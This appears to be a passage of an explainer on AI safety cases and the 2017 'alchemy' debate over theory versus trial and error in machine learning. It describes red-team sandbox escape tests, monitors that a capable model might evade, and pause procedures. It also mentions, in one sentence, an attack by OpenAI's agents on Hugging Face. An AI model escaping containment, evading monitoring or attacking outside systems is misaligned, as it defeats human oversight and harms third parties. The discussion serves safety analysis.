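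OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the company reviews the case for a training run. A colleague from outside the team that wrote the case writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, adds that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

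According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. Outsiders have only OpenAI's own account of how well this works.

Tests alone could not support such a case. Suppose a red team, whose job is to attack the system, has a model try 10,000 times to escape from its *sandbox*, the closed environment in which it trains. If every attempt fails, the rule of three puts the escape rate below 0.03% per attempt, with 95% confidence. A training run of ten million similar episodes could still include 3,000 escapes. A monitor that independently caught 99% of them would miss 30. The real number could be higher, because a model clever enough to leave the sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor, so the two safeguards may fail together,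 as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

Training also changes the model thousands of times during the run. These changes affect the containment part of the argument least, because gradient descent does not alter the sandbox or reconnect the computers to the internet. But a sandbox that contained a weaker model may not contain a stronger one, so developers must also renew the evidence that it works. OpenAI says it has teams of its strongest models continuously attack the sandbox.

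Monitoring can check each new version while it trains. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An hour may be too long if the harm happens in minutes. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Using that evidence is another form of partial credit, and it assumes that the larger run will not produce behaviour absent from the smaller ones.

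The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that frontier AI will produce outcomes nobody could have expected, so a developer's list of worrying scenarios will be incomplete in potentially fatal ways. The National Academies committee identifies a related problem in cars and robots. Engineers can test a detector for unfamiliar objects only on examples they already have, and before deployment they can't check whether those examples resemble what the machine will meet. In a safety case, a developer can state such an assumption and explain what it will do if the assumption proves false, but it will still lack the missing evidence.

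Developers also need a rule for when a safety case expires. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities, and must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on 30 November 2026. Before building more powerful systems, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient, starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to measure and compare across companies, but reinforcement learning can change what a model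 does without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A threshold based only on perplexity could therefore miss the changes that most need a new safety case.

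## Whether working without theory is a defect: the "alchemy" dispute

No theory predicts how a large trained model will behave, and researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in the field or a normal stage in a technology's growth. The best-known exchange took place in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received a "test of time" award there for a ten-year-old paper on kernel methods, and Rahimi compared machine learning with alchemy in his acceptance speech.

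### What Rahimi and Recht asked for

Alchemists made useful discoveries without knowing why their recipes worked. In *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Hutson summarises Rahimi's similar charge against machine learning researchers, which is that they do not know why some algorithms work and others don't, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing an architecture. According to Synced (2017), Rahimi said that machine learning systems now govern healthcare and could influence elections, and that he wanted society to build them on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy".

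1. Researchers often justify a method only by showing that it raises a benchmark score.
2. A higher score shows that a whole system did better on one test. It does not show which part was responsible, or whether that part will help elsewhere.
3. People now use these systems where an unexplained failure can do serious harm.
4. So researchers should put more effort into finding out why their methods work.

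In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht wrote that the most important part of rigour was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted simple theorems and the kind of simple experiments an experimental physicist would run, which explain one effect at a time. They did not ask anyone to invent less or to slow down.

The re-tests of optimizers described earlier support the second premise, since many claimed speed-ups came largely from a badly chosen learning rate for AdamW. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* lists the remedies that Rahimi and several colleagues proposed in 2018, which were to delete parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works and to run basic sanity tests on its results. Hugging Face's rule of changing one thing at a time is similar to the deletion tests, but an engineer who keeps a change because it helped may still not know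 why it helped.

The addendum also describes a side effect of tuning. Practitioners adjust a network's architecture until gradient descent or Adam can train it, so the architectures they keep suit those optimizers. A new optimizer that lowers the training error faster may therefore do worse on test data. That would be a result of the earlier tuning, not evidence that the old optimizer is inherently better at learning.

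Rahimi and Recht corrected one of their examples. They had argued that gradient descent is fragile, citing a training run that failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague found that the cause was an ordinary software bug. The new rounding had changed Adam's memory setting from 0.999 to 1, so the running average ignored every new slope and the program ended up dividing by zero. The correction did not affect two other examples in which adding the same numbers in a different order led training to very different solutions. It helps their case, because a simple check was enough to tell a bug from a real property of the algorithm.

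### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, responded the next day. LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued from history:

1. Working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them.
2. This is because theorists study simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance.
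3. Machine learning researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, although the networks worked.
4. So it is dangerous to condemn a method because theory has not caught up with it.

LeCun compared researchers who stick to provable methods with someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing they are somewhere else.

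The third premise has some force, because researchers in those years preferred convex methods such as the support vector machine. But a preference for theory was only one of the things that held neural networks back. Nguyen writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that faster hardware and large data sets were crucial to their later success. Nobody can say how many of the ten years a more open-minded field would have saved.

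LeCun's conclusion is reasonable, but Rahimi and Recht could accept it. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) makes the same point, while crediting LeCun with good points about the roles of tricks, evidence and theory. The speech was easy to misunderstand, though. According to the addendum, "alchemy" was not meant as an insult, but Rahimi had used it in the speech as the opposite of knowledge.

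Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, wrote that "math for math's sake won't help" and that the problem was teaching. LeCun had probably become good at building networks by running more experiments than almost anyone else, while newcomers saw only whole models that worked as if by magic. Rahimi wanted experienced builders to pass on what they knew in small pieces. He agreed that alchemical approaches were important because they speed up progress and fix immediate problems. Google's later tuning playbook partly meets his request.

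In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that a lack of theory should not stop people from developing useful algorithms. But he argued that someone who wants to understand the subject can sensibly start with the cases that are easiest to analyze and work outwards. The two-weight network is a good example, since it helps to explain the edge of stability even though it can't be used to find the right learning rate for a large model.

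Barak also compares cryptography before Claude Shannon's work, and before Diffie and Hellman's, to alchemy. That comparison is less reassuring than LeCun's examples because attackers try to break ciphers, and a lack of reported breaks is weak evidence that a cipher is secure.

### Did theory come later, and was it safe to wait?

LeCun lists the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as devices that preceded their theory. The steam engine fits well, since James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769 and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. Other cases are mixed. Radio came before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves from his equations before anyone produced them. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what computers could compute before electronic computers existed. Nguyen adds spaceflight and semiconductors,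 which grew out of physics that could already make strong predictions.

The aeroplane supports both sides. The Wright brothers flew without a complete theory of lift, but they had first built a small wind tunnel and measured the forces on many model wings, which is the kind of simple experiment Rahimi and Recht were asking for. "Almost always" is therefore too strong, and people who lacked a theory sometimes still ran controlled experiments.

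LeCun's argument also leaves out the harm people suffered before the theory arrived. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) recounts that manufacturers made high-pressure boilers before they properly understood them, and that for decades designers and operators learned largely from accidents. Leveson (1994), in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, drew the parallel with software that controls dangerous machinery. The lecture slides *Topics in Software Saftey* count 233 steamboat explosions in the United States between 1816 and 1848, with 2,562 deaths, though slides are a weak source for exact figures.

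Carnot's theory appeared in the middle of that period, but it concerned how much work an engine can get out of heat, not when a boiler will burst. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia did more relevant research, investigating boiler explosions for six years. It exposed common errors and myths, set out guidelines for design and construction, and recommended laws, especially on the training of engineers, but explosions continued afterward.

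Some accidents had little to do with missing knowledge, and a theory of heat would not have prevented them. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills on a boiler that exploded at Greenwich in 1803. The boy trained to run the engine had gone to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve.

The history therefore supports LeCun's claim that a technology can advance a long way without theory, but it doesn't support the further claim that this is safe. It also suggests that the most useful knowledge for safety may be narrower than a general theory, as long as someone deliberately looks for it and the people running the machines apply it.

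### Photo sharing and medicine

Rahimi wanted the standard to depend on the application. Live Science quotes him as writing that "alchemy is fine" for a photo-sharing service. If such a service ranks holiday pictures badly, its owners can see the complaints and change the settings the next day. If medical software misses a tumour, a correction may come too late to help the patient.

Methods that could do more harm need stronger evidence, but that evidence does not have to be a theory. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without an agreed explanation of how they work, and Nguyen notes that medicine can achieve reliable results with only partial understanding. Controlled trials provide much of the assurance that a full explanation would otherwise give.

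Machine learning can copy this only in part. A drug stays the same molecule after its trial, but retraining changes a model, so the retrained model needs new evidence. Nguyen also points out that practical and ethical limits stop medical researchers from improving a treatment by rapid trial and error against a score. Model builders do this all the time, which makes a good score easier to get and weaker as evidence.

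### Which kind of rigour is missing

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, divides rigour into three kinds. The examples in the table come from earlier sections.

| Kind of rigour | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Clear terms and aims | Deciding whether a robot vacuum cleaner should collect dirt or leave a clean floor |
| Epistemic | Findings that researchers can reproduce, predict and explain | Working out why a wider layer needs a smaller learning rate |
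| Operational | Systems that perform reliably in use | Running the old tests on every new version |

In aeronautics, operational rigour rests on well-understood theory, but Nguyen argues that in AI it takes the place of theory. Rahimi and Recht say the field lacks epistemic rigour, above all explanation. LeCun does not deny this, but he thinks operational success can properly come first, so the two sides disagree mainly about the order of work and about tone.

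Nguyen blames part of the epistemic problem on the lack of principles that predict good settings. There are exceptions, such as the theory of very wide networks behind μP and the scaling laws that predict a large model's loss.

Understanding how a system works does not guarantee that it is reliable either. The symbolic AI programs of earlier decades followed explicit rules, and their programmers could trace every step. These programs had strong epistemic rigour in Nguyen's sense, but they performed poorly outside restricted settings.

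For alignment, Nguyen thinks the priorities are reversed. Developers can make a system more capable by improving its score on a suitable test. To prevent a catastrophe, they first have to decide what the system must never do, and then predict whether it will keep its intended objectives in conditions unlike its training. MIRI has argued something similar for years.

### MIRI's case for understanding first

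Nate Soares set out MIRI's position in a 2015 post, *MIRI's Approach*. He accepts that trial and error has produced many useful AI systems and calls extensive testing essential, but he denies that testing would be enough for an AI more intelligent than people.

1. A powerful search process can reach its goal by routes that its designers did not expect.
2. Designers test under the conditions that they think are relevant.
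3. So a system can pass every test and then fail because of something they left out.
4. With a smarter-than-human system, developers need unusually high confidence before they try it in the real world.
5. So they must also understand how the search works and why it should find only acceptable solutions.

Soares illustrates the first three steps with a 2002 study in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution did not use the capacitors, which human designers consider essential. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board without radio signals would have missed this.

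The example is good evidence against relying on simulated tests, but weaker evidence for theory. A proof based on the same simulated board would have had the same gap. The physics of radio was already well known, and the designers' mistake would have been thinking it irrelevant. Moving the real circuit to another room might have exposed the problem faster than a theory of evolutionary search would have.

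Soares also thinks researchers lack basic concepts. He asks how anyone would program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Even with that much computing power, nobody knew how to build a system that learns a model of the world in which it can reliably identify carbon atoms. In Nguyen's terms, this is a lack of conceptual as well as epistemic rigour.

Soares compares the problem to chess. In 1950 Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfectly, but it took another 46 years to build Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. Deep Blue could not search every possible game, but its designers used concepts that Shannon had made clear. However, Soares's historical cases are all successes, and he does not count the theories that led nowhere.

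The commenter jacob_cannell replied that developers could demonstrate safety by experiment, starting with a population of childlike AI systems and breeding from the safest. In his view, machine learning resembles computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations and nobody tries to prove that a new technique is better. Soares answered that builders of *expert systems*, programs with large collections of hand-written rules, could have said the same in the 1970s. Judea Pearl and others then found a general way to represent uncertain causes and effects, which replaced a class of improvised rules. jacob_cannell objected that this method had displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were replacing most of the rest. Events since 2015 favour him on that point, although it concerns performance rather than safety.

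### The 2013 conversation

In October 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI discussed similar questions with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, both then at Stanford. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript. Amodei asked whether the difficulty of predicting a general AI should lead researchers to try harder for formal guarantees or to think in more statistical terms. Steinhardt preferred the statistical approach. Yudkowsky wanted something more like proof. He hoped to prove things about how a system reasons and changes itself, but not about the outside world, which he thought existing formal logic described badly.

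Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee "to do what the guarantee actually says". If 1,000 independent draws from a barrel all succeed, he would accept that the next has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, though the rule of three gives a more cautious limit of 3 in 1,000. But a real-world trial that follows 10,000 simulated ones is not a draw from the same barrel. The PAC guarantee fails for the same reason when users have a different camera.

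His example was an AI that makes people happy because its goal is to make them smile. It behaves well as long as it has no other way to produce smiles. Once it becomes powerful enough, it covers the world with smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because a system with such a crude picture of people would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that its programmers had misunderstood the AI because they had only watched what it did.

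Amodei suggested that there might be some correlation between an AI being safe and actually working. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an AI can work without being safe. Ordinary debugging would remove many dangerous flaws if Amodei was right, but if Yudkowsky was right, the most dangerous ones would not hurt performance, so tuning for performance would not fix them.

Karnofsky thought researchers would solve the hard problems more easily later, in a laboratory "where you're able to poke your AI", than by pure theory. According to MIRI's summary of the discussion, Yudkowsky answered that development might be so fast and hard to control that researchers would have no time left to solve the problems once better tools existed.

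They also disagreed about how AI research proceeds. Yudkowsky said people first look for effective algorithms and only then try to interpret them. Steinhardt thought researchers alternated between the two, since nobody can debug a program without some understanding of it. Yudkowsky also believed neural networks had "lost", but Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". The later success of neural networks proved Steinhardt right about that, but their performance improved much faster than researchers' ability to explain it, as Yudkowsky's general description would suggest.

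### Is iterative engineering the better bet?

Some safety researchers answer MIRI by arguing that mathematical proofs have contributed little to deep learning's gains in capability, so theory will probably contribute little to its safety. A usable theory would give stronger assurance than repeated engineering, but repeated engineering is the better choice if no such theory is ever developed.

Theory's record is poor, but μP and Shulgin's work on Muon both gave developers usable guidance on learning rates. Theory's advocates can also reply that developers judged it only by whether it improved capability. Certified training reduces accuracy, so a field that rewards accuracy will tend to neglect it.

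Success in improving capability also doesn't show that the same method will make systems safe. A failure usually shows up as a lower score when engineers tune for accuracy, but tuning against a safety test may hide the flaw from the test, as in the example of the patched models. MIRI's side has a difficulty too, because nobody has developed the theory it wanted. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in 2022 a co-founder of MIRI wrote, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that humanity was not going to solve alignment.

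Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in "An Alchemy, Not a Science", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*Resources for Chapter 11*). In the book's online material, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* accepts that engineering usually matures through trial and error. Early submarines often flooded or exploded, for example, while modern military ones rarely implode. But they say it is too dangerous for humanity to learn about alignment this way. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* also argues that a mistake with a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, whereas a badly built steam engine kills its driver at worst.

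This argument holds only if all those comparisons stop applying at the same point, where a failure becomes too large to learn from. Analogies can explain that claim but can't establish it. Critics quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* complain that the book offers "vague theoretical arguments" and parables instead of evidence.

Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he would be much more optimistic if he expected AI disasters to grow gradually enough to plot on a chart. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence for the engineers' view, because OpenAI survived its mistake and then proposed new safety procedures. But society as a whole also survived decades of steamboat explosions, and engineers still did not learn from them fast enough to prevent the next ones.
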